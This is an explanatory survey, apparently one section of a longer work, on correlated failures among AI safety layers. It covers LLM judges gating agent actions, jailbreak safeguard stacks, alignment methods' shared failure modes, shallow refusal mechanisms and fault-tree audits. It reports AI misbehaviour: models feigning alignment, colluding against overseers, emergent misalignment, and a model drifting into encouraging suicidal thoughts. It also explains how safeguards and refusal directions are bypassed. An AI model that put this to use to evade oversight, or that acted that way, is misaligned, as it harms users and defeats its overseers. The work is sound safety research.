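The difference between the two kinds of pair is better supported than the claim that either kind is independent. It is clear when Yang combines the three test sets, but on each set alone the margins of error mostly overlap. During the original tests, the provider had answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for one version of Opus with an older version, and usually only the log showed the switch. The difference remained when Yang later repeated the tests with a fixed version of each Claude model. Sonnet, now in an older version, missed 21 dangerous actions instead of 95 when referrals counted as catches. Yet under the strict definition,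 two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules with one judge 1.88 to 2.18. So how often a gate fails seems to change more easily than which other gates fail with it.

Nobody adapted the actions in these tests to get past the gates, so Yang warns that a score near 2 does not measure how well the gates protect against an attack aimed at the cases both miss.

### Judges from different companies

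Three of Yang's four judges came from one company, which might explain why they missed the same actions. To check this, Yang tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek on two of the three sets. Under the strict definition, the DeepSeek judge paired with any of the other judges counted as between 1.26 and 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude models. Paired with the rules, it counted as 1.83 layers.

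Earlier studies found that language models from different developers share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, among 130 models, that the more accurate ones erred more alike. Its measure adjusts for accuracy, because two good models would otherwise seem alike simply from both being usually right.

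A model that checks another model's work is likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

Work from 2026 measured how much information a panel of judges provides. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The number of effective votes in a panel of k judges is

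k / (1 + (k − 1) × average phi).

With nine judges and an average phi of 0.391, this gives 9/4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

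Effective votes describe how much a panel's average varies, which matters when a majority decides. When any one gate can block an action, the relevant measure is Yang's multiplication-equivalent layers, which describes how often every gate misses. For Haiku and Opus, the two formulas give similar results, 1.40 votes and 1.32 layers, but they can diverge in larger stacks or when miss rates differ.

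Kohli's figures may overstate how often the models were wrong together. Kohli treated the answer most of 100 human readers chose as correct, and deliberately included many sentences on which those readers disagreed. Some shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

More recent models show the same pattern on a different task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small, openly available models was only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges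 from 1.9 to 3.8.

On this test, however, the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%). The mixed panel did best on a second set of questions, about the safety of answers. As with Yang's rules, judges have to be competent as well as different from one another.

Yang left open whether a judge that isn't a general-purpose chat model would fail on different cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, give some reason to doubt it. They tested two "decision models" on marking essays, chatbot replies and similar work. These models write no text and only assign a probability to each permitted answer. When the decision model Jev was wrong despite being at its most confident, ordinary LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, against about 50% if their errors had been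 independent. For the other model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%. But Decider is itself an adapted language model, so a judge built on quite different principles might still do better.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average error correlation, 0.77, among forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This figure is harder to interpret, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Only Yang's study tested gates for agents' actions, but the others make it unlikely that the overlap among Yang's judges is peculiar to one company or one test set.

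### Seven safeguards and three quantities

A fixed test set cannot show how a stack performs when someone is trying to defeat it. Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, studied seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model answer a request that it should refuse. They published the work in August and revised it substantially in November. The safeguards were:

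- a filter for improbable text and another for unusual sequences of characters;
- two probes, which look for signs of harm in the model's internal activity, one early in its processing and one midway;
- a guard model, a separate language model that classifies prompts and answers;
- an added instruction that encourages the model to refuse;
- a component that answers several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority.

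Most tests used Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, and 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark. An automated attack adapted itself to each safeguard, and the researchers ran the main attacks three times.

They distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one "failure correlation":

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerable behaviours | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests succeed | Whether the same requests are dangerous for both |
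| Shared missed inputs | Give identical prompts to every safeguard | Whether both let the same prompt through |
| Breaches of the assembled stack | Attack all the safeguards working together | What an attacker can achieve against the real system |

### Correlation without any safeguards

The pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model had a phi between 0.49 and 0.65 for shared vulnerable behaviours. Alotaibi and colleagues found similar overlap when they ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguard. Any two of those runs tended to succeed on the same requests, with an average phi of 0.620. The highest phi for a pair of safeguards was only 0.026 above that average, far less than the variation between runs. The attack and the requests alone could therefore explain the overlap, so it is not strong evidence that the safeguards have the same weaknesses.

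The test gives no reason to blame any particular combination of mechanisms, but it does not show that the safeguards are independent, since independent safeguards would have a phi near zero. Pairs that included the guard model had a much lower phi, at most 0.11, but largely because the guard model stopped nearly everything and so had few failures to share.

The August version found positive correlations in all 15 pairs it could measure and attributed them to the safeguards surrounding the same model. In an earlier version, searches against different safeguards could share a sequence of random numbers, so two safeguards that did nothing could face exactly the same attack and appear to fail together. The revision gave every search its own sequence, added the comparison with no safeguards, and withdrew the conclusion that the shared model explained the correlations.

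To measure shared missed inputs, the researchers gave every safeguard 800 prompts from just one of the three runs. The filter for improbable text and the early probe had a phi of 1, the highest possible value, because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the unprotected model's answers. A company that saw only the phi might conclude that the two depend on the same mechanism. Alotaibi and colleagues therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any comparison of safeguards.

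### The whole stack

The attack succeeded on about 74% of requests when Vicuna had no safeguard and on 3% when it had only the guard model. With all seven safeguards, it succeeded on 2.3%, but the difference could easily be chance. Because the guard model hid the effect of the other six, the researchers also tested those six without it.

They estimated how those six safeguards would perform together by counting the requests that had defeated every one of them separately, which was 47.3% of the total. When they attacked the assembled stack, 57.3% of requests succeeded. The best of the six had allowed 64.7% on its own, so stacking helped, but by less than half as much as estimated. They also assembled four pairs of safeguards, and none did better than its stronger member alone.

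Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards, but randomness in the attacks probably explains part of it. Each run against the unprotected model succeeded on about 74% of requests, and two runs had a phi of 0.62. By the formula for joint misses, both runs would succeed on only about 67% of requests. Treating the runs as tests of two separate layers would therefore predict a 67% breach rate for the unprotected model, about 7 points too low. The gaps for the four real pairs of safeguards were 7 to 9 points. One pair was the two text filters, which blocked hardly any of the attack prompts and so had little opportunity to interact.

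Interactions between safeguards are more clearly responsible for the false refusals, because the harmless prompts involved no attack. When each safeguard was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Some safeguards change the prompt or the model's instructions, and others then react to the altered result. The guard model alone had refused 26, so adding the other six safeguards more than tripled the false refusals without a detectable improvement in security.

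### How far these results carry

The results for seven safeguards around Vicuna are a poor guide to how well safeguards protect a current model. Both models that Alotaibi and colleagues protected date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The second, Llama-2-7b-chat, refuses much more readily than Vicuna. The attack succeeded against it so rarely that phi varied from 0.17 to 0.50 between pairs of unprotected runs, which is too much variation to compare safeguards. With the seven-layer stack, no attack on Llama succeeded, but the stack also refused every harmless prompt. Without the guard model, the stack again did worse than the estimate from single layers, with 6.3% of attacks succeeding instead of the estimated 1.3%.

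The figures also depend on the attack. The guard model let through 3% of attempts in the main test but 19% under a different kind of attack that made about a thirtieth as many tries. Combining one safeguard's result against one attack with another safeguard's result against a different attack could therefore be badly misleading.

The labels were another source of error. A language model decided whether each answer was harmful, and a human who reviewed 618 of the answers, mainly difficult ones, judged more of them harmful than the model did. The main result did not change when the human's labels were used, because no pair without the guard model exceeded the correlation between unprotected runs.

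### What the two studies agree on

Both studies recommend measuring the complete stack, and neither supports multiplying the miss rates of similar safeguards. Yang's gates all read the same unchanged text and any one of them could block it, so the stack's miss rate on a fixed set of actions is the rate at which all the gates miss together, which a reader can calculate exactly from every gate's verdict on every action. In the jailbreak study, some safeguards changed what the others received and the attacker adapted to each arrangement, so a calculation from separate tests was only an estimate.

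Yang's most encouraging result, the near-zero correlation between rules and judges, has no close equivalent in the jailbreak study. That study did not test rules about what an agent may do, which are the kind Yang measured. It did include two simple text filters, but one blocked none of the main attack's prompts and the other almost none, so neither was a useful backup against that attack.

Yang notes that the correlations between judges are similar to the August figures for the jailbreak safeguards, which ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. That similarity became weaker evidence of a common pattern after the November revision, in which repeated attacks on an unprotected model produced a correlation of the same size.

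### Shared mechanism or shared difficulty

The correlation between judges could come from a shared blind spot or from well-disguised actions. Yang tested one possible blind spot, concealed or indirect commands, and found that these got past two judges together less often than other commands did, although there were few such cases.

Researchers usually try to separate the two explanations by measuring how difficult each case is and checking how much of the correlation remains among cases of similar difficulty. The result depends heavily on which systems' failures they use to measure difficulty.

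| Study | Measure of difficulty | How much it explains |
|---|---|---|
| Yang | Misses by the other two judges | 54% or 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the definition of a miss |
| Yang | Misses by the other two judges and the rules | 32% or 48% of the excess joint misses |
| Alotaibi and colleagues | Successful attacks on unprotected Vicuna | 71% of the average correlation |
| Kohli | Disagreement among human readers | 7% to 14% of the accuracy lost to dependence, in the main test |
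| Hossain and colleagues | Errors by small open models | Almost none of the correlation between leading models in one test, about a tenth in another |

These percentages measure different things, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, difficulty tends to explain more when it is measured using systems similar to the safeguards under test. If every large language model misreads a certain kind of command, the other judges will miss it too, and Yang's method will classify it as a difficult case. A person or a simple rule might recognise the same command easily. The method can therefore count a blind spot shared by the models as shared difficulty.

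Goel and colleagues tested whether harder questions could explain why more capable models make more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on those questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend. The test did not identify the cause, which may be that developers use similar training data, copy one another's methods or train on text from one another's models.

An experiment would have to change one possible cause while holding the others fixed. Alotaibi and colleagues suggest keeping the safeguards the same and changing the model they protect. If the shared model causes the remaining correlation, making its own refusals more robust should reduce that correlation. A similar experiment for judges would train two otherwise similar models on different data and test whether they still miss the same actions. Hossain and colleagues tried something close to this by giving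 three small models further training as judges. The correlation between the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, so that kind of training alone probably does not explain why leading models share so many errors.

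## Do methods for aligning AI models share ways of failing?

Most of the safeguards in those studies surrounded models that had already had safety training. Developers can combine several methods to align a model, which means getting it to behave as they intend. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether seven of these methods would fail in the same circumstances, and concluded that the cheapest ones share almost all their weaknesses. Research on trained models suggests that different safety behaviours may also rely partly on the same internal features.

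### Seven methods and seven conditions

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing, a stage called pretraining. Developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Four of the methods fit into this process at little extra cost:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the model for answers that people prefer.
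- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements those people with an AI that judges answers against written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.
- Representation engineering finds patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

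The other three would require bigger changes:

- In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and training rewards the one that convinces a human judge.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AIs can do, a stronger model learns from the combined result, and the cycle repeats.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.

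Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode of a method if the method has a non-negligible chance of failing when that condition holds. They consider seven:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or the loss of performance.
- **Capability growth:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Early deception:** models begin pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
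- **Collusion:** AI systems that should check one another cooperate against people instead.
- **Emergent misalignment:** fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many unrelated areas.
- **Hard evaluation:** judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- **Dangerous generalisation:** a model behaves well in training but dangerously in unfamiliar situations.

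In the table, "yes" means that Dung and Mai consider the method vulnerable.

| Method | Cost | Capability growth | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RLAIF | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
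| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have identical rows in the table. RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because people provide all the feedback and there is no second AI to collude with. Dung and Mai attribute the similarity to a shared training pipeline. Each method fine-tunes a pretrained model on judgements of what a good answer is, and they differ mainly in who judges. All three inherit anything harmful the model learned in pretraining.

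Dung and Mai also cite a 2024 experiment in which several standard methods failed on the same problem. Hubinger and colleagues trained models with a backdoor that made them misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and training against adversarial prompts could all fail to remove the backdoor.

### Choosing a combination

A designer who wants backups should look for methods with few weaknesses in common. RLHF and RLAIF share five of the seven failure conditions, and weak-to-strong training shares the same five. Debate and representation engineering share only dangerous generalisation, although debate has at least five weaknesses of its own.

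Dangerous generalisation could therefore defeat both debate and representation engineering by itself. Without it, both methods could fail only if early deception, which threatens representation engineering, occurred alongside one of the four conditions that threaten only debate: capability growth, collusion, emergent misalignment or hard evaluation. The need for two conditions is less reassuring if they tend to occur together. For example, models that already deceive their developers may also be more likely to collude.

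Dung and Mai recommend research on representation engineering and debate as a pair, but it is not clear that developers could combine them. Representation engineering works on a model that already has its abilities, whereas debate is based on the assumption that a model learns its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose model whose developers had used debate.

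Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure condition in the table. But if developers won't pay for Scientist AI, only representation engineering remains, and either early deception or dangerous generalisation could defeat it. Scientist AI is also the only method that Dung and Mai consider safe from dangerous generalisation, so that one problem could defeat the other six methods even if a developer combined them all.

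### How far to trust the table

The table's entries are judgements, not measurements, and Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory. They also left out monitoring, safety evaluations and other controls on a finished model, which they consider promising additions because these controls work so differently from the methods in the table. The table therefore cannot show that a whole AI system lacks independent layers. For example, an agent's gate can still block a payment when the model's training has failed.

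Counting conditions also gives likely and unlikely ones equal weight. Two methods that share a condition don't necessarily fail together every time it holds. Similarly, two email filters can both do badly on cunningly written emails, yet each may catch some that the other misses. Foom, a science journalism website, reported that companies' usual methods all tend to fail at the same time in some foreseeable scenarios, which is a stronger claim than the table supports.

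The count also depends on how Dung and Mai drew the columns. "Capability growth" covers two different problems. RLHF breaks down when a model's work is too advanced for people to judge, however gradually it reached that level. RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable mainly to sudden jumps in capability, which could leave the previous generation of AI too weak to supervise the next. If each problem had its own column, RLHF would no longer share this weakness with the others. "Cost" is a different kind of problem because it affects whether anybody will use a method, not whether it works.

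In places, the table and the text disagree:

- Iterated amplification has "no" for early deception and collusion, but the text warns that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both.
- Scientist AI has "unclear" for capability growth, but the text concludes that this is a failure mode.
- The discussion describes representation engineering as vulnerable only to deception, although the table and the detailed analysis both include dangerous generalisation.

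These differences remain in the conference version that Dung and Mai published in 2026. They matter most for iterated amplification, which Dung and Mai recommend in their discussion as one of the two methods with the fewest weaknesses. Going by the text, iterated amplification has four weaknesses, twice as many as representation engineering.

The finding about RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training holds up better, since none of the discrepancies involves them. Even if the capability column were split in two, all three methods would still share the failure modes of early deception, emergent misalignment, hard evaluation and dangerous generalisation. The least certain of these entries is the one for RLAIF on emergent misalignment. Dung and Mai inferred it from RLAIF's similarity to RLHF, because it isn't publicly known whether the models in the original experiments had been trained with RLAIF.

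### The first few words of an answer

Experiments on trained models provide more direct evidence that the pipeline can be a common cause of failure. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained versions of two open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with their base models. They measured how much training had changed each model's predictions for every token (a word or part of a word) of a harmful answer. The change was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

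Safety-trained Llama opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests. When the researchers began the base model's response with a short refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model could usually continue a refusal, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching the model to begin one.

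Much of the model's safety therefore depends on the opening words of its answer. If an answer begins in some other way, the training has little influence on what follows. Qi and colleagues argue that this helps explain several vulnerabilities that had seemed unrelated.

They attribute the pattern to what the model encounters in training. People who write example answers don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, the reward depends on the model's own answers, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces an answer that needs correcting later.

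Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical explanation. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so the later tokens have little left to teach. Suppose that after a certain point the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability above 1 − ε. The gradient of its predictions, which determines how far training can shift them, then starts out smaller than

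C√(2ε),

where C is a limit on how strongly the model's parameters affect its raw scores for each token. If ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.2C, so later tokens can change the model only slightly. The result covers both supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

Real models do not meet this assumption. In two Llama base models, the measured probabilities rose after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. At that value the bound equals C, which is not a useful limit. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings can continue the same refusal, and they take the measurements to support a weaker version of the idea.

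Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, explain the same pattern differently. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive a training signal from many places, while later tokens contribute only to their own predictions. Bach and colleagues argue that this happens with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO. If either explanation is right, a developer who combines several methods from the usual pipeline may strengthen the same few early tokens each time.

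However, different training can reduce this weakness. Qi and colleagues added training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. This extended the effect of alignment further into the answer and often made the model more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

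*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that first writes an assessment of the conversation and then decides whether to help. Training then affects the whole assessment instead of just the opening of a refusal. But when the researchers changed the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match. Much of the model's safety now depended on the decision instead of the opening words, although training had also made the reply itself more resistant.

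### Is refusal a single mechanism?

Several separate mechanisms could produce refusal even if it depended on a few words of text. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a pattern across those numbers that can be strong or weak at any moment. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction largely controlled refusal in the models they studied. Strengthening it made the models refuse even harmless requests, and removing it made them stop refusing many harmful ones. Such a direction would be load-bearing for every kind of refusal.

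Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from refusal. They gave three open models harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights", and then asked whether the request could cause harm. Strengthening a "harmfulness" direction inside the models tended to make them answer yes. Strengthening the refusal direction made them more likely to decline but didn't change their assessment of the request, so they still tended to answer no.

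The harmfulness signal can persist when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. Training a model to accept harmful requests also barely affected the harmfulness signal. A detector that read this signal did about as well as the guard model Llama Guard 3, or better. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that internal signs of harm became clearer as a harmful answer grew longer. Such a detector could therefore back up refusal, but not when the model fails to recognise a request as harmful.

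*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) also challenges the idea of a single refusal direction. In all the models they studied from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the researchers found groups of up to five directions, at right angles to one another, that each influenced refusal. Suppressing one direction could still weaken another in later layers, so they applied a stricter test of independence, in which suppressing either of two directions must leave the other unchanged. Several directions passed.

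Independent directions may be only partial backups for one another. When Wollschläger and colleagues suppressed such directions one at a time, the models answered some harmful requests each time, and the model in which they suppressed several together answered more. The directions all seem to contribute to refusal, with each able to make up for only part of another's loss. Hydra features, which another group described in 2026, are closer to full backups because they stay inactive until something suppresses the features that normally act first.

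Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, suggest how the two accounts might be compatible. They compared eleven sets of requests that a model might decline, including dangerous requests, incomplete questions, tasks it can't do and harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. Each set had its own direction, and most pairs of directions had a similarity of about 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles.

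Yet strengthening any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and only the style of refusal differed. Some of this similarity is a ceiling effect, because the models usually refused nearly everything at the strengths used for the main results. Better evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Joad and colleagues found a small set of features shared by all eleven kinds of refusal, along with many specific to one or a few kinds.

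Refusal in these models thus appears to have a shared core and more specialised parts. When Joad and colleagues suppressed the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or impossible, or that treated them as human. All three models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the researchers note that much larger models may have more redundant mechanisms.

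### A core wider than refusal

Other safety behaviours may depend on the character that a model plays. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models of 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the models' activations across roles. The activations differed mainly by how closely the role resembled the model's usual persona, a helpful assistant. This pattern was very similar in all three models, although they came from different companies.

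Moving a model towards the assistant end of this axis made it more helpful and harmless. In long conversations, models sometimes drifted the other way by themselves, particularly when users were distressed or asked the model to reflect on its own nature. In one simulated conversation, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced harmful replies without making the models less capable. Lu and colleagues conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its assistant persona, so behaviours that depend on this persona could weaken together.

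Research on emergent misalignment supports Dung and Mai's view that representation engineering could protect against it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a "toxic persona" feature was active in every misaligned model examined. Misalignment increased when researchers strengthened the feature and decreased when they weakened it. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models that had never had safety training, as we would expect if pretraining is part of the cause.

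*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) looked at which features changed when narrow fine-tuning made four models misaligned. Features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the assistant's identity all became weaker. One round of fine-tuning could therefore weaken both a model's refusal of dangerous requests and its responses to people in crisis, which a developer might have counted as separate protections. But most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with safety, so the study does not show that a single mechanism controls these behaviours.

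Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, partly because different kinds of fine-tuning can make models misaligned in different ways. Models that use the same internal parts may also use them for different purposes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) notes that the circuits for quite different tasks can overlap substantially. It therefore looks for attention heads (components that move information between tokens) shared by several misaligned models, then tests whether those heads have comparable effects in each.

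## How can an auditor find the mechanism that carries the load?

Researchers are still working out which internal features a trained model's safety depends on. The software around the model is easier to audit, because its parts have names and an engineer can switch them off. An auditor can look for the load-bearing parts in five steps:

1. State each safety claim precisely, and treat each claim separately.
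2. List the parts that the proof or argument for the claim relies on.
3. Find the minimal sufficient sets, the smallest sets of parts that are enough to uphold the claim if they work.
4. Derive the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of parts whose joint failure defeats the claim.
5. Test the result on the running system.

A part that forms a minimal cut set by itself is load-bearing.

### Two claims and five parts

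Suppose the company gives its office agent a separate machine for payroll work. The machine's firewall has a network allowlist that permits connections only to an internal file store and the payment system. The agent still reads some untrusted text there, such as supplier invoices. The company again claims that secrets do not leave the company and that untrusted text cannot trigger a payment.

Five parts matter for these claims:

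- **M**, the gate, which must intercept every outgoing action
- **C**, the comparison of labels inside the gate
- **S**, the secrecy labels
- **I**, the integrity labels
- **N**, the network allowlist

The gate keeps secrets in if M, C and S all work. The allowlist can also do this alone, because an email that the gate wrongly approves has no route to the outside. This assumes, for now, that a payment order cannot itself carry a secret. Secrecy therefore has two minimal sufficient sets, {M, C, S} and {N}.

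Payment safety has only one, {M, C, I}. The allowlist doesn't help because it has to let the agent reach the payment system.

### Fault trees

Engineers often find cut sets with a fault tree. They write the event they want to avoid at the top and the failures that could cause it below. An OR junction means that any one of the failures beneath it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND junction means that all of them must happen.

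For secrecy, the top event is a secret leaving the company. Beneath it is an AND junction, because both the gate's protection and the allowlist must fail. The gate's protection has an OR junction of its own, because it fails if M, C or S fails. In symbols, a secret can leave if

(M fails or C fails or S fails) and N fails.

Multiplying this out gives three pairs. The payments tree is a single OR junction with three branches, so each branch is a cut set.

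| Claim | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal cut sets |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | {M, C, S} and {N} | {M, N}, {C, N} and {S, N} |
| Payment safety | {M, C, I} | {M}, {C} and {I} |

The allowlist adds a second layer of protection for secrecy but not for payment safety. If each part independently had a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of losing payment safety that year would be about 3%, and the chance of losing secrecy would be about 0.03%.

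Merging the two claims into one, such as "the agent is safe", would hide this difference. The merged claim has the cut sets {M}, {C}, {I} and {S, N}. It fails as soon as the gate does, so an auditor who looked only at these sets would not learn that the allowlist still keeps secrets in.

The use of fault trees spread after accidents. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency gave up quantitative risk analysis because an early calculation gave such a low chance of mission success. It returned to it after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The nuclear industry had begun using probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the NRC published its own fault tree handbook in 1981.

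### Why either list gives the other

An auditor who knows all the minimal sufficient sets can find the minimal cut sets without drawing a tree. A claim holds as long as one sufficient set is intact, so each cut set must contain at least one part from every sufficient set. The smallest sets that do so, called minimal hitting sets, are exactly the minimal cut sets. The same rule turns the minimal cut sets back into the minimal sufficient sets. A NASA contractor report on aircraft safety analysis credits this duality to Reiter and uses it to build fault trees automatically.

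A part is therefore load-bearing exactly when it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. The two sets for secrecy have no part in common, so no part is load-bearing for secrecy. M, C and I are all load-bearing for payments because they belong to its only set.

If an auditor overlooks the allowlist when listing the sufficient sets, M, C and S will look load-bearing for secrecy, and the company may spend too much on protecting them. If the auditor lists a set that doesn't suffice, load-bearing parts will look as if they have a backup, so each entry in the list needs its own evidence.

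The method also assumes that an extra fault never cancels the effect of an earlier one. This can be false. If the gate has a bad comparison but then crashes and blocks everything, the crash protects the secrets. An auditor should not count on this, so it is reasonable to assume that extra faults can only make things worse.

### Starting from attacks

If there is no proof, an auditor can start from known attacks. Mittal and Thakkar (2026), in *Trust a Few*, developed a version of this for security protocols, which rely on assumptions such as a key staying secret. For each attack, they list every assumption that would rule it out on its own. The smallest sets of assumptions that stop every attack are the least that the protocol has to rely on.

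In one example, Bob wants to be sure he has just spoken to Alice. He sends her a random number, and she returns it with both their names and her digital signature. Three assumptions might matter: that Alice's key is secret, that Bob's key is secret, and that the number is new. An attacker with Alice's key could forge the reply, and an attacker who recorded an earlier reply could replay it if Bob reused the number. The secrecy of Alice's key and the newness of the number are therefore load-bearing, while the secrecy of Bob's key does not matter for this goal.

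In another attack, the attacker uses both keys to forge one reply from Alice and another from Bob. Keeping either key secret would stop this attack, but that doesn't show that Bob's key can back up Alice's, because the attacker could leave out the part that involves Bob. An auditor can identify a backup only from minimal attacks, which would fail if any part were removed.

In a second version of the protocol, Alice encrypts her reply with one shared key and then again with another. An attacker now needs both keys to forge a reply, so each key backs up the other.

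Mittal and Thakkar automated the search by having a protocol verifier test a candidate set of assumptions. If the verifier finds an attack, the program records what would have stopped it and proposes a new set. They applied this method to 18 goals in ten protocols. In a repaired version of Kerberos, a widely used login system, they found that the client could verify the server's identity without one of the stated assumptions. The method's answers are complete only for attacks the verifier can find, just as an auditor's answers are complete only for the attacks on their list.

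### Reading the parts off a proof

A model checker is a program that tries to prove that a system, described in a formal language, can never enter a forbidden state. If the proof fails, the program can often show the steps that lead there. If the proof succeeds, the program usually reports little more than that, so the user doesn't know which parts of the system the proof needed.

*Efficient Generation of Inductive Validity Cores for Safety Properties* (Ghassabani, Gacek and Whalen, 2016) addresses this problem using inductive validity cores. An inductive validity core is a set of parts from which the model checker can prove the property without the rest. It is minimal if no smaller set within it is enough. A minimal core is therefore a minimal sufficient set backed by a machine-checked proof.

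Their first example is a program that combines each new input with its previous output, takes the absolute value of the result and adds it to a running total. The total can never be negative, however the program combines the numbers in the first step, so the minimal core leaves that step out. An ordinary dependency diagram would include it because its result affects the total.

The simplest way to find a minimal core is to remove each part in turn and retry the proof, leaving the part out if the proof still works and putting it back if it doesn't. This always yields a minimal core, as long as each proof attempt finishes.

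However, the order of removal can change the answer. If the auditor tests the office agent's secrecy claim by removing the gate (M) first, the proof still works because of the allowlist (N). The auditor can then drop C, S and I as well, which leaves only N, so the allowlist looks load-bearing. If the auditor removes N first instead, the proof still works because of the gate. The remaining core is {M, C, S}, and the allowlist looks useless. Both cores are correct, but the auditor needs both to see that neither protection is load-bearing.

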